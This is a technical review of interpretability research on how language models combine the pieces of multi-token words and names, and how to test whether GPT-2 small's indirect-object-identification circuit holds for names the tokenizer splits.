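In detokenization, a model's early layers combine the tokens of a word or name into one representation. This often happens at the last token, the first position from which the model can attend to all of them.

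### How early layers join the pieces

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, found signs of this process in GPT-2's weights without running the model on any text. A head's attention score depends on the two tokens and their positions, and the researchers isolated the part that depends only on the tokens. For " Jackson", head 7 in the first layer scores " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael" highest of the 50,257 possible earlier tokens. For "iens", it favours " sap", the first half of " sapiens". The first layer also has a general bias towards nearby tokens. Combined with the token scores, this bias would make the head attend from a surname to the first name just before it, though the weights alone don't show what later layers do with the information.

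Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, studied the result of this process, mainly in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. They first tested whether a simple classifier could use the vector at the last piece to tell real words from nonsense words made by shuffling pieces. It was 89% accurate at layer 13. With the vector at the second-to-last piece it reached only 61%, so the difference mostly appears once the word is complete.

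They then tried to recover the word itself. They split words that normally take one token, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and checked whether the vector at "ts" was closer to the input vector for "cats" than to any other in the vocabulary. They repeated this with typos, which also break words into pieces. A word that always takes several tokens has no input vector to compare with, so for those words they used a method called Patchscopes.

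| Words tested in Llama 2 7B | Best success rate at one layer | Recovered in at least one layer |
|---|---|---|
| One-token words, split by force | Over 80%, layer 15 | 93.2% |
| One-token words with a typo | About 40%, around layer 15 | 66% |
| Words that always take several tokens | 64%, layers 5 to 7 | 77.4% |

The other three models they tested (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Yi 6B) showed similar trends.

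### Reading a whole word from one vector

*Patchscopes* (2024) describes a general way to read a hidden state by moving it into another prompt. The experimenter chooses a source (a prompt, a position, a model and a layer) and a target with the same four parts. To read a word of several tokens, Kaplan and colleagues used the same model on both sides:

1. Run the model on a text that contains the word, and save the vector at the word's last piece in some layer.
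2. Give the model the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)", with the saved vector in place of the input vector for X.
3. Let the model continue, and count a success if it writes all the pieces of the original word.

The model receives a single vector in the second prompt and none of the earlier pieces. If it still writes the whole word, that vector must have contained enough information to identify the word. Failure is harder to interpret. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the 22.6% of words they never recovered may be missing from the model's internal vocabulary, but the saved vector could also hold the word in a form that the model can't use at its input. They took the words from Wikipedia text rather than a list of names, so these rates are only a rough guide to how well a model would assemble "Emilee".

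Kaplan and colleagues also tested which parts of the model combine a word's tokens. In two-token words, the second token attends strongly to the one before it during the first two or three layers, and much less after that. The MLPs contribute later. When the researchers split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and removed the few MLP outputs that resembled the whole word (about 5% of layers), recovery fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of random MLP outputs made almost no difference.

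Llama 2 named the right capital for 95% of countries with one-token names, and for 88% when Kaplan and colleagues split those names in two. Removing random MLP outputs reduced accuracy on the split names to 74%, and removing the outputs that resembled the country's name reduced it to 41%. A circuit for recalling capitals from split names would therefore have to include the MLPs that assemble the name.

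### What happens to the pieces

Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, asked whether the hidden state at a name's last token contains information about the tokens before it. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict from a hidden state which token is at that position or a nearby one. They tested the probes on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, using CounterFact subjects from prompts that the models completed correctly.

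At most positions, the probes could still identify the current and previous tokens after the early layers, but at the last token of a subject their accuracy dropped sharply. In "Star Wars", for example, the probes soon became much worse at identifying " Star" and " Wars" from the vector at " Wars". Accuracy also dropped at the last token of ordinary words with several tokens and of names in Wikipedia articles. The drop was much smaller at the first and middle tokens of a subject.

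By contrast, the probes could almost always identify the previous token from the vectors of one-token subjects. This makes sense, because the previous token isn't part of the name, so there is nothing to merge. The last token of a long name therefore isn't fully equivalent to a one-token name. A later head that relies on information about the previous token might work on one-token names but fail on longer ones.

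A failed linear probe doesn't show that the information is gone, although Feucht and colleagues call this effect erasure. Kaplan and colleagues had Llama 2 write out all the pieces of most words from a single vector at layers 5 to 7, within the range where Feucht and colleagues measured the loss. Both results would make sense if the vector represents the word as a whole and the model reconstructs the pieces when it writes them. The probing study covered only entities that the models had learned about, so the results may differ for the names of people who aren't famous.

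### How many layers assembly takes

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used patching to follow the process layer by layer. They split one-token words into smaller pieces and measured how closely the vector at the last piece matched the whole token's vector near the end of the network. Some splits worked much better than others. Llama 2 recovered "poor" from "po" and "or", but did badly at recovering "error" from "err" and "or".

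"Poor" and "error" both end in the piece "or", so only their first pieces distinguish them. Busigin and Pinter copied the attention output at "or" in layer 1 (counting from 0) from the "poor" run into the "error" run, which moved the final vector towards "poor". Across 6,409 such pairs, this closed 53% of the gap. For pairs that share their first piece, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the MLP output closed 53%. So attention brings information about the first piece to the last one, and the MLP combines it with the piece already there.

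In longer words, the middle tokens pass information along and can partly substitute for each other. Disrupting all of them at once in five-token words reduced the match at the last token by 21%, which is 1.6 times the sum of the effects of disrupting them one at a time.

The two stages appeared in all 12 models, but their depth varied. This table shows the first layer at which replacing the vector at the last piece closed at least 80% of the gap, for pairs of words that differ only in their first piece:

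| Model | Number of layers | Two tokens | Three tokens | Four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 28 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 | 7 | 13 | 15 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 7 | 14 | 17 |

Busigin and Pinter found that models with learned vectors for absolute positions, such as GPT-2, needed more layers than models whose attention heads have direct access to relative positions. They suggest that GPT-2 first has to compute which token comes just before another, but they didn't test this explanation.

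They didn't include GPT-2 small, where the IOI circuit's S-inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8 and the heads that detect the repeated name are in earlier layers. If GPT-2 small needed as many layers as GPT-2 Large to assemble a name, it might not finish before those heads use the name. With only 12 layers, GPT-2 small may well assemble names sooner, but someone extending IOI to longer names would have to check.

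The right layer also depends on the measurement. In Llama 2, Busigin and Pinter could patch a two-token word successfully at layer 2, while Kaplan and colleagues' comparison with input vectors worked best at layer 15. Patching only requires that later layers can finish assembling the word, whereas the comparison requires the vector to already resemble the whole word's input vector.

Splitting one-token names by force produces names of several tokens that can be compared with the whole name, but some splits make the model misread the word. Given "advance" and "d", Llama 2 predicted "raft" as a continuation, apparently because it treated "d" as the start of "draft". Busigin and Pinter acknowledge that this method can't test a name such as "Emilee", which has no one-token form.

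### From an athlete's name to a sport

Google DeepMind's 2023 study of athletes, which read each sport from the last token of the name, also examined how the model assembles names it has to look up. Many first names and surnames are single tokens, but "Michael Jordan" is two tokens, and neither alone identifies the basketball player. The researchers used 1,500 athletes in baseball, basketball and American football for whom Pythia 2.8B gave the right sport a probability above 50%. Each prompt began with the example "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", followed by a similar sentence about another athlete.

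Some names had two tokens and others had three or more. When asked why a diagram showed padding, one of the researchers guessed that they had left-padded the prompts to make them equally long. He added that they could have used only two-token names.

The model combined the tokens in layers 0 and 1. Removing the attention outputs of either layer ruined the lookup, while replacing all attention outputs from layer 2 onwards with their averages reduced accuracy only slightly. MLPs 2 to 6 then turned the combined tokens into a vector from which a linear classifier could read the sport. For two-token names, the researchers could replace the first stage with the sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname. They didn't try this for longer names.

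A sum creates a problem for the lookup. Suppose a neuron should respond to Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, who both played basketball, but not to Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan. If its input is a weighted sum s of the tokens, then

s(Michael Jordan) + s(Tim Duncan) = s(Michael Duncan) + s(Tim Jordan)

If both scores on the left are above the neuron's threshold, at least one score on the right must be too, so a neuron that responds to both players' names also responds to at least one wrong combination.

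Google DeepMind compared two ways a model could avoid this problem. In single-step detokenization, many neurons each detect a combination of tokens, such as "Michael" followed by "Jordan", and directly output all the facts the model has stored about that person. In hash and lookup, the first MLPs scramble the sum so that names that share a token no longer have similar vectors, and later MLPs match the scrambled vectors to facts.

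The evidence was clearly against single-step detokenization. This hypothesis predicts that the MLPs work independently, but cutting the connections between them reduced performance. It also predicts that the same neurons matter for every fact about a person, but across nine facts about Michael Jordan, different facts mostly depended on different neurons. When neurons that helped to output the sport responded to a combination of names, earlier layers had usually done most of the detection.

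The hash and lookup hypothesis did somewhat better. The MLP outputs lost most of the structure of a sum, as it predicts. But pure scrambling would affect familiar and unfamiliar names alike, and the early MLPs produced larger outputs for familiar ones. Information about the sport also built up fairly smoothly over the layers instead of appearing only at a lookup stage. The researchers rejected the strict version of the hypothesis and thought a looser one might be partly true, though they found it very hard to test. They thought they had mostly failed to explain how the MLPs work.

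An experimenter can still use the vector these layers produce without knowing how they compute it. But, as with Mitsubishi Electric, the last token isn't always the right position to take it from. For some athletes, the main head that extracts the sport attended to the second-to-last token of the name. The researchers suspect that the model had already identified these athletes by then, for example after four tokens of a five-token name.

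### Copying a token or copying a word

IOI requires the model to write a name as well as recognize it. Induction heads, which help continue repeated phrases, can copy a name one token at a time. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) showed that models also have heads that copy whole words, called concept induction heads. The paper studied Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B.

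To find these heads, they wrote prompts in which a sequence of random tokens occurs twice, followed each time by the same word or name. Suppose the word is "waxwing", with the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". The prompt ends with the second "w", so "ax" should come next. They replaced the first half of the prompt with other random tokens, which removed the word to be copied. Then they restored one head's output at the token just before the second "w" and measured how much this raised the probability of "ax":

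word-copying score = P("ax" with the head restored) − P("ax" without it)

At that position, the next token is "w". A head that carries the whole word should help predict "ax", but a head that copies only the next token should not. The score for token copying uses random tokens instead of words and measures the probability of the next token.

The scores were averages over 1,024 CounterFact subjects or random sequences, and few heads scored high on both. As a check, Feucht and colleagues measured whether any head promoted the second of several random tokens, and the largest effects were at most a third as large as those for real names. This suggests that the heads carry meaningful units instead of arbitrary lists of tokens. Attention patterns also supported this interpretation. When the next word was "windowpane" ("window", "p", "ane"), the token-copying heads attended to "window" and the word-copying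 heads to "ane".

The word-copying scores were tiny, however. The top head in Llama 2 raised the probability of the second token by only 0.0011 on average, and that was about ten times as much as the runner-up. The ablations are stronger evidence. Feucht and colleagues gave the models lists of ten words to copy or translate, and replaced the outputs of the highest-scoring heads with their averages:

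| Task in Llama 2 7B | Token-copying heads ablated | Word-copying heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Copy nonsense tokens | Fails | Little change |
| Translate words into English | Little change | Falls |
| Give synonyms or antonyms | Little change | Falls |
| Copy English words | Little change | Little change |

The model could still copy English words after either set of heads was ablated, because the other set could copy them too. When the researchers ablated 32 token-copying heads and asked Llama 2 to repeat a sentence, it began to paraphrase, writing "my comments on his lines" instead of "my comments to his lines". In another experiment, they moved the outputs of the word-copying heads from a prompt that translated "child" from Spanish to Italian into one that translated another word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then wrote the Chinese word for "child". These heads therefore seem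 to carry a word's meaning more than its spelling.

Token copying and word copying were less separate in some models. Ablating token-copying heads also damaged translation in Pythia, and ablating word-copying heads also damaged the copying of nonsense in OLMo. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the two functions may be partly fused in Pythia because it trained on much less text.

Copying the meaning may not be enough for names. A paraphrase can keep the sense of a sentence, but writing "Emily" for "Emilee" is a mistake. Unusual names may therefore depend more on token-copying heads than common words do, though these experiments didn't test that.

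### Why one-token names hide the difference

When a name is one token, the next token is also the last token of the next word. A head that attends to " Mary" could be copying either a token or a whole word, and its attention pattern can't show which. The word-copying score can't be computed either, because it measures the probability of a second token, and " Mary" is only one token long.

When Feucht and colleagues repeated their ablations on one-token words in Llama 2, removing word-copying heads still hurt translation more than it hurt exact copying, but the difference was smaller than for words of two or three tokens. They suggest that token-copying heads can help with translation when every word is a single token. IOI can't be used to make this comparison because it involves only exact copying.

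The name mover heads in GPT-2 small could therefore belong to either type, or do something different from both. They find the answer by avoiding the repeated name, whereas induction heads continue a repeated sequence, so the results for induction heads may not apply to them. Wang and colleagues' copy score can't distinguish these possibilities, since it only shows that the heads output the one-token name they attend to.

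Two-token names would allow a better test. A head that copies single tokens has to attend to the first piece to start the name, while a head that carries the whole name could attend to the last. An experimenter could check where the name movers attend from the final " to", then restore their outputs at that position and measure the probability of the second piece given the first.

### Where to patch a split name

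The simplest choice is to patch only the last piece of the name, following the last-subject-token convention from factual recall. This works well once the model has assembled the name at that position. If the experimenter patches earlier, later layers will combine the new last piece with the old first piece. For example, replacing the input vector for one name's last piece with that of another creates a third name. Patching later avoids this, but it can still miss the effect of heads that read the earlier pieces, such as those that copy token by token. The experimenter may then wrongly conclude that a name doesn't matter when the model is reading it from another position.

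Patching all of a name's tokens at once avoids mixing two names and includes the earlier tokens. It requires names with the same number of tokens, or a rule for matching their tokens, which span-level methods of circuit discovery provide. But it can't show which token matters or whether the model has assembled the name yet. At the input, it replaces one name with another, so we learn nothing about the model from a large effect there. In later layers, it can miss information that has already been copied to other tokens, as when IOI's previous token heads copy information about " John" to " went".

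Patching each piece separately shows where the information is, but it can underestimate the effect of pieces that back each other up. In Busigin and Pinter's five-token words, the separate effects of the middle pieces add up to less than two thirds of their joint effect. A small effect for every piece therefore doesn't mean that the whole name has a small effect.

A reasonable approach is to patch the last piece and the whole name separately at every layer and compare the effects. If the two effects become equal while both are still large, patching the last piece is enough from that layer on. If patching the whole name still has a larger effect, the experimenter can patch the earlier pieces, first together and then one at a time, to find where the rest comes from. Names of two, three and four tokens are best tested separately, because longer names can take more layers to assemble.

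## Testing whether a circuit holds outside the filtered data

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit using single-token names such as " Mary" and " John". If the tokenizer split " Emilee" into " Emi" and "lee", GPT-2 small might process the name with the same heads, use those heads differently, or rely on other heads. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested the circuit on personal names that the tokenizer splits. Existing methods could run this test, and experiments with other changes to the prompts give some idea of what to expect.

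### How to run the test

1. Write the same sentences with four combinations of names: both one-token, only the giver's name split, only the recipient's name split, and both split.
2. Check that the model does the task in all four sets, using the same scoring rule.
3. Ablate everything outside the published circuit and measure its faithfulness on each set.
4. Find a new circuit for each set separately, and test every circuit on the other sets.

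Splitting the giver's and the recipient's names separately helps because the model only has to recognize the giver's name but has to write the recipient's.

An experimenter can get split names in two ways. One is to use names that the tokenizer always splits, matched to one-token names on frequency and number of letters, as Nayeem and Rafiei did with pairs like Emily and Emilee. The other is to force a split in a one-token name such as " Mary", which keeps the name the same but gives the model tokens it rarely saw in training. If the circuit fails on both kinds, the split itself is a likely cause. If it fails only on forced splits, the cause may be the unfamiliar tokens.

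A split name also makes the sentence longer. As a control, the experimenter can keep the one-token names and add a word between the two mentions of the giver, as in "went back to the store". If this lowers faithfulness as much as the split name does, the extra distance explains the drop.

GPT-2 small's accuracy on IOI depends heavily on the scoring rule in step 2. It was 99.3% when Wang and colleagues compared the two names, but 79.7% in the dataset of Moghadasi and Ghaderi, where the right name had to be the first word. An experimenter who used one rule for one-token names and another for split names could mistake a difference in scoring for a difference in the model. Comparing the two names' first tokens is a simple rule that works for all four sets, as long as those tokens differ.

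Wang and colleagues define their circuit as a set of heads at particular positions, about 1.1% of all combinations of head and position. In step 3, the experimenter therefore has to decide how to apply the circuit when a name takes up two positions instead of one. A reasonable choice is to keep the circuit's heads for the second " John" active at both tokens of the giver's name.

A bigger problem is that the circuit omits the heads that join the pieces of a name. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs intact in all their experiments, so any MLPs that help assemble the name would keep working. But their ablation replaces the outputs of most early attention heads with averages, probably including those that carry " Emi" to "lee". The circuit could then fail just because the pieces of the name were never joined. To check this, the experimenter can repeat step 3 with all the early heads left intact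 at the name's tokens. If faithfulness recovers, the later part of the circuit probably works for split names too. A fair comparison requires the same change for one-token names.

### Comparing the old and new circuits

For step 4, Rai and colleagues have a procedure that an experimenter could reuse. They made variants of a task, found a circuit for each from 600 prompts, and tested it on 200 others. To see whether the circuit from variant A works on variant B, they calculated

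shortfall = f(circuit from B, data from B) − f(circuit from A, data from B)

where f is faithfulness. Some shortfall is expected by chance, so they estimated how much faithfulness varies within one variant. They drew two random samples from its test prompts, with replacement, measured the same circuit on both, and repeated this 2,000 times. The difference that 95% of these pairs stayed below is the noise floor. A circuit fails to transfer only if its shortfall is larger than the noise floors of both variants. For a test of names, the samples should again be of names rather than prompts.

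Circuits can transfer between one-token names and split names in both directions, one direction or neither. If GPT-2 assembles a split name and then treats it like any other, circuits will probably transfer in only one direction. The circuit found on split names would include the assembly step as well as the usual heads, so it should also work on one-token names. The circuit found on one-token names would lack the assembly step, so it would probably fail on split names. Failure in both directions would be stronger evidence that the model uses a different mechanism for split names.

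The overlap between two circuits' connections is also worth measuring. Rai and colleagues divide the number of shared connections by the number that appear in either circuit. This gives 0.58 even for two circuits found on separate halves of the same data, and 0.026 for two random circuits of that size. An overlap of 0.5 between the circuits for one-token and split names would therefore be close to the overlap between two circuits found for the same task.

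A circuit found on a dataset that mixes one-token and split names could score well on both while combining two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues showed the same problem across tasks, using a dataset that was half IOI and half continuing a repeated list. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on the mixture had a faithfulness of 0.63 on both tasks. But the circuit found on IOI alone scored only 0.24 on the lists, and the circuit found on the lists alone scored −0.47 on IOI, which is worse than ablating everything.

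The experimenter should also check that each circuit explains the data it was found on. When Rai and colleagues used edge attribution patching, a fast approximate method, to find seven IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, six had a faithfulness below 0.3 on the variant they came from. There is little point in testing whether such circuits transfer. The more accurate version of the method that Rai and colleagues used for their main results did not have this problem.

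Some recent tools cover parts of this test. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software package, reports a circuit's faithfulness separately for each variant of a prompt. It can also test a circuit on a related task without finding a new circuit. *Certified Circuits* (2026) tests IOI circuits on prompts with distracting objects and places, and counts a circuit as correct only if its most likely next token is the answer. This stricter score would reveal a circuit that still ranks the right name above the other name but whose most likely next token is no longer a name.

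### What a split name should change in the IOI circuit

The following is inferred from Wang and colleagues' description of the heads and is not an experimental result. In the first case, the giver's name is split into several tokens, as in "When Mary and Emilee went to the store, Emilee gave a drink to".

The duplicate token heads should still detect the repeated name, but probably by matching its tokens separately. One of the two main heads is in layer 0, so it can use only the vectors of individual tokens. It should match the second " Emi" with the first and the second "lee" with the first. If the other person were Ashlee (" Ash" and "lee"), the second "lee" would match both names. The other head is in layer 3 and might already be able to use a partly assembled name. Wang and colleagues found that both heads attend strongly to earlier copies of a token in random text, which is consistent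 with matching individual tokens, but they didn't examine how the heads detect a match.

With a one-token giver, the induction heads at the second " John" attend to " went". Emilee is split into " Emi" and "lee", so at the second " Emi" the induction heads should attend to the first "lee", as they would in any repeated phrase. They should attend to " went" and point back to the giver only at the second "lee". An experimenter who patches "the token after S1" without allowing for this could accidentally replace half of the name.

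The S-inhibition heads then have to keep the name movers away from both pieces. Wang and colleagues summarize their experiments on these heads with the formula

logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t

Here p is 1 if the signal about the giver's position is correct and −1 if it points to the recipient. The value t is 1 if the signal about the giver's name is correct, 0 if it gives an unrelated name, and −1 if it gives the recipient's name.

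This formula suggests how much splitting the giver's name could reduce the logit difference. If the position signal still works but the split makes the name signal useless, the logit difference should fall from 3.55 to about 2.45, the value Wang and colleagues measured with unrelated names. The right name would still be about 12 times as likely as the wrong one. The drop would be larger if the position signal covered only "lee", because the name movers could then attend to " Emi" and start writing the giver's name.

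A recipient whose name is split into several tokens is a harder case for the name movers. To complete "When Emilee and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model has to write " Emi" first. The name movers must therefore attend to " Emi", unless they copy whole words, as concept induction heads do in larger models.

The order of the names may matter here. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) found that when the answer is the second name, GPT-2 small's name movers locate it through a feature that marks the name after "and". In "John and Emilee", the token after "and" is " Emi", the piece a token-copying head has to copy. This cue isn't available when Emilee comes first, so the model may find recipients whose names are split into several tokens easier when they come second.

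Once the model has written " Emi", predicting "lee" should be easy. The prompt already contains " Emi" followed by "lee", so ordinary induction heads can copy the continuation without using any information about who receives the drink. High accuracy on "lee" would therefore be poor evidence that the IOI circuit works. The exception is when both names start with the same token, as with Emilee and a name split into " Emi" and "lia", because the second token is then the first to distinguish the two people.

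If the usual name mover heads failed on a name split into several tokens, the backup name mover heads might take over and keep the logit difference high, which would hide the failure. The experimenter should therefore measure each head's contribution as well as the total logit difference.

### The closest experiment uses "Person X" and "Person Y"

Each label in Rai and colleagues' "Person X" and "Person Y" version of IOI has two tokens, although the model only has to supply the second. Rai and colleagues found separate circuits for names and labels, each with 5% of the model's connections:

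| Model | On labels, circuit from labels | On labels, circuit from names | On names, circuit from names | On names, circuit from labels | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.39 |

The middle four columns show faithfulness. In all three models, neither circuit transferred to the other's data. Only seven of Rai and colleagues' 136 comparisons between variants failed in both directions, including these three. A slower method that ablates each connection directly gave a similar result in GPT-2 small, where the circuit found on names scored 0.62 on labels, compared with 0.90 for the labels' own circuit.

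The model is nearly perfect on these labels, so poor performance can't explain the result. But the circuits still partly worked on each other's data. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on names was about two thirds as faithful on the labels as the labels' own circuit, so the two probably share important parts.

This experiment resembles the case in which two names share a first token. "Person" appears at every mention of either person, so a repeated "Person" doesn't help identify the giver, and the model has to choose by the second token.

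Rai and colleagues' result is less informative about names like Emilee. The model doesn't have to combine "Person" with "X", because the letter alone identifies the person, and the prompt supplies the first token, which the name movers would otherwise have to write. Letters also differ from names in other ways, such as how often they appear in ordinary text as the recipient of a drink. A test could separate these effects by using real names that still share a first token, as in "Aunt Mary and Aunt Susan", with a prompt that ends in "Aunt". If the circuit found with plain names worked well on these prompts, the letters would be the more likely reason for the result.

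### Averages hide variation among one-token names

Before blaming a poor result on names that span several tokens, an experimenter has to know how much results vary among one-token names. The best evidence is the 2024 blog post that reports an error rate of 1.348% for GPT-2 small on about 9 million BABA prompts. But on the prompts where Lisa gave something to Katie, the logit difference averaged almost zero, with a standard deviation of 1.19, so the model chose the wrong name about half the time.

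Such pairs have the highest failure rates, but most of the errors must come from other pairs. The 100 names form 9,900 ordered pairs, with about 900 prompts for each. Even if the model had failed on every prompt where Lisa gives something to one of the five recipients it fails on most often, that would be about 4,500 of the 125,000 errors.

The post also gives a mean logit difference of about 1.8 for prompts with other recipients, roughly half of Wang and colleagues' 3.56. The 1.8 figure probably covers only prompts in which Lisa is the giver, since it comes from a search within a subset of the data. The overall error rate of 1.348% supports this reading. If logit differences followed a bell curve with a mean of 1.8 and the reported standard deviation of 1.35, the model would choose the wrong name in about 9% of prompts. With a mean of 3.56, a standard deviation of about 1.6 would match the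 actual error rate. The post therefore gives no good reason to think that Wang and colleagues overestimated the average.

If a test used only a few split names, one pair as difficult as Lisa and Katie could make tokenization appear to have an effect. A larger set of names makes this less likely. Showing the results for every pair also helps, because a circuit can be faithful on average and still fail on particular names. This may well be true of the published circuit in GPT-2 small, which reproduces few of the model's mistakes.

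### What happens when the recipient's name appears twice

Another kind of test changes the sentence instead of the names. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence about Mary, errors became more common and the mean logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. They noticed that the S-inhibition heads began to attend to the extra "Mary", a behavior they had not studied in the original prompts.

GPT-2 small often gets prompts right even when both names are repeated. A 2024 study of how far the circuit generalizes added "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink. A rule that removes every repeated name would leave no answer, yet the model still chose Mary with about 89% confidence. The study argued that this mismatch raises doubts about how general the circuit is.

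A 2026 blog post put the extra name inside a place name, comparing prompts in which the two people go to "Mary Park" with prompts in which they go to a park with an unrelated name, such as "Cedar Park". Across 128 matched pairs, all with one-token names, the extra "Mary" reduced the logit difference by only 0.23 on average. Accuracy was 95.4% with the unrelated name and 94.5% with "Mary", a difference of about one prompt.

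The duplicate token heads detected the repetition. At the extra "Mary", they put 53% to 57% of their attention on the first one, compared with almost none at "Cedar". But most S-inhibition heads still attended mainly to the second mention of the giver, and the name movers still attended mainly to the recipient, so a repeated token isn't enough to suppress a name. The post didn't patch any heads, so it can't show what else the S-inhibition heads respond to.

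The difference from Wang and colleagues' result suggests that how the extra name is used matters. Mary is the subject of her own sentence in their prompts, while "Mary" in "Mary Park" is part of a place name. The two experiments also used different templates, so this is only a possible explanation.

This is mildly reassuring for split names. If Emilee and Ashlee both end in "lee", the duplicate token heads may detect a false match, much as they do with "Mary Park", and the later heads might again be unaffected by it. But this false match would occur at the giver's second mention, where the S-inhibition heads attend, so it could do more harm than a match in a place name.

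### The same heads can read different signals

Two circuits can also contain the same heads but use them differently. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt. The method starts with the heads that affect the answer. For each one, it looks for the smallest set of signals from earlier parts of the model that make the head attend where it does, then does the same for the heads that sent those signals.

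In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear groups, one for each order of the names, and the 15 different wordings made little difference. The wording mattered more in Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, so a result about which prompts share a circuit in GPT-2 may not hold for another model.

One of GPT-2's name movers, head 9 in layer 9, uses different signals in the two groups. When the recipient comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly", four earlier heads add a signal to "Kelly" that Franco and colleagues describe as marking the second item in a pair. The name mover uses this signal to find that name. When the recipient comes first, it uses more general signals about the structure of the sentence. This agrees with the 2024 finding about the name after "and". A language model wrote the descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues treat them as suggestive. In GPT-2 small, 63% of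 the signals had a description that passed their statistical test.

Rai and colleagues' results also differ between the two orders. Their circuit for prompts with the recipient second scored 0.55 on prompts with the recipient first, almost as high as the 0.59 scored by that order's own circuit. The circuit for prompts with the recipient first scored only 0.52 on prompts with the recipient second, compared with 0.85 for that order's own circuit.

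Similarly, when Franco and colleagues translated the prompts into Spanish, French and Portuguese, the multilingual model mGPT used many of the same heads in every language, but the signals between them often depended on the language. Split names could also change the signals without changing the heads. An experimenter who only compares lists of heads might then conclude that nothing has changed, even if a different signal leads the name movers to attend to " Emi". Each comparison should also keep the two name orders separate, so that a difference between them doesn't look like an effect of the split.

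### IOI in a model without word pieces

If every name is one token, a model can solve IOI with a much simpler circuit than GPT-2's. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained tiny models on a symbolic version of the task whose only words are six single-token names. Each sequence gives two names and repeats one of them, and the model must predict the other.

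A model with one layer and one attention head could only guess between the two names. With two heads, it was always right. At the final position, the output of the first head was close to the sum of the vectors for the two names, while the output of the second was close to the right name's vector minus the wrong one's. Adding the two outputs cancels the wrong name and strengthens the right one:

(right + wrong) + (right − wrong) = 2 × right

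In practice the match was only approximate. A model with two layers and one head per layer also solved the task, but by passing information from the first layer to the second.

This simple calculation depends on having one vector for each name. It has no equivalent of GPT-2's chain of duplicate token, S-inhibition and name mover heads, so one-token IOI doesn't by itself require that chain. Adhikari suggests that GPT-2's circuit may be more complex because the model had to learn many tasks at once. Handling multi-token names could be one of those tasks, but the experiment doesn't test this. The dataset has only 60 possible sequences, and every training batch contained all of them, so the results can't show whether the circuit would work for a new name.

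### Circuits for adding numbers of different lengths

The most detailed evidence from a task where both inputs and answers vary in length comes from addition. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) studies problems of the form "a + b =" in Gemma 2 2B. Each number has one to eight digits, which gives 64 combinations of lengths. Sun scored multi-token answers using the prediction for each token in turn.

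For each combination, Sun estimated how much the model's predictions would change without each of its 79,000 or so connections. Ranking the connections by importance made it possible to compare any two combinations with a rank correlation. Those with a correlation of at least 0.6 fell into about five families:

- both numbers have the same length
- the lengths differ by one digit
- the first number is longer
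- the second number is longer
- the second number has a single digit

The number of families depends on the threshold. At 0.4 there is only one, and close to 1 every combination is its own family. So Gemma seems to have a common set of important components whose relative importance changes with the lengths of the numbers, rather than exactly five addition circuits. Mapping the similarities with a method that doesn't use a threshold showed much the same groups.

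Sun also tested accuracy on 1,000 problems for each combination and found that the model generally did better when the longer number came first. In some cases, swapping the lengths changed accuracy by more than 20%, even though the total number of digits stayed the same. Sun concludes that Gemma doesn't make full use of the fact that a + b equals b + a. But Sun didn't change the circuit to see whether accuracy improved, so the link between the circuits and the errors is a correlation.

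Gemma uses one token for each digit, so a longer number always has both more digits to add and more tokens to read. These results can't separate the two effects, so they aren't clear evidence about tokenization. Longer numbers can also require more carrying, produce longer answers and move the plus sign.

Llama 3 would allow a better test because its tokenizer encodes numbers of up to three digits as single tokens. Going from two digits to three makes the numbers longer without adding tokens, while going from three to four also splits each number into more than one token. If the circuits changed sharply at four digits in Llama but not in Gemma, tokenization would be the likely reason. The experimenter would still have to account for the longer answers, for example by choosing sums whose answers have the same number of tokens.

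## Finding circuits when inputs differ in length

To test a circuit on names that the tokenizer splits, an experimenter has to work with prompts of different lengths. They can change the prompts until they match, or use a method that doesn't need them to match. The main options, from simplest to most general, are:

| Approach | What lines up | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Filler words | Positions after the filler | Changes the sentence |
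| Left padding | The end of each prompt | Leaves earlier names out of line |
| Named roles | A few chosen tokens | Someone has to know which tokens matter |
| Ignoring position | Nothing | Mixes effects from different positions |
| Labelled spans | Every part of the sentence | Someone has to design spans that keep the same order |

### Filler words, left padding and filtering

Many automatic methods compare an original prompt with an altered one by subtracting the model's internal values at each position, so the two prompts in a pair must have the same length. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) describe their CircuitKIT package, which can drop a pair whose prompts differ in length, add neutral tokens to the altered prompt, or leave the pair as it is.

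The package normally drops such pairs, because a misaligned pair would add false signals to the scores. Dropping them left 265 pairs from a dataset of 334 harmless and harmful requests. Losing a fifth of the data may be acceptable, but if the dropped requests differ from the rest, it can skew the sample in the same way as the single-token filter.

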